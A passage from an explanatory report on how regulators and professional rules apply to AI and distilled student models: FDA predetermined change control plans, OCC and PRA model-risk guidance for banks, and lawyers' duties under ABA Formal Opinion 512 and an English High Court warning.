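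For software that does count as a device, the FDA can approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes each change, how the manufacturer will test the result and what the change could affect. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might cover retraining a student on new notes from the same hospitals and checking it against fixed acceptance tests. A change of teacher would be harder to describe in advance, because it can alter almost anything the student does.

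### Guidance for banks

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a version that excludes generative AI (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative models remain subject to the general expectations for how banks manage risk.

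In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners fill the gap. Following a presidential order, the agency uses that term for everything it used to call AI. Examiners may look at sixteen areas, including permitted use, testing, suppliers and human review. The framework bases risk on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication, so a small student model that approves loans would deserve more scrutiny than a leading model that drafts internal memos.

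Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank may record before deployment and after any material change: what the system is for, what it is not for, which data it can use and when a person must step in. The bank's inventory may also record the system's provenance. These records resemble the opening of an assurance case, although the framework creates no new requirements. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions and risk levels for examiners in September, as Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

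British guidance is older and doesn't exclude generative AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk. It applies to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Since April 2026, the regulator has expected firms with that permission to assess their stress-test models against it too. In October 2025, it discussed with 21 firms how to apply the principles to AI. Independent validation is the most useful principle for a distilled model, because it requires someone other than the developer to test the student. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the UK's conduct regulator, which protects customers, applies its existing rules to AI and has made no new ones.

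### Lawyers' duties

Lawyers' duties come mainly from professional rules that predate AI. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers who use generative AI still have duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty towards courts. They need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite cases invented by AI could face sanctions as serious as contempt proceedings.

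A firm that runs a student model on its own machines has a good answer to questions about confidentiality, but it still has to show that its lawyers know where the model tends to fail. Neither the opinion nor the warning requires a test score. The most direct evidence of the lawyers' knowledge would be records of the firm's tests on unfamiliar jurisdictions and of the corrections its lawyers made afterwards.
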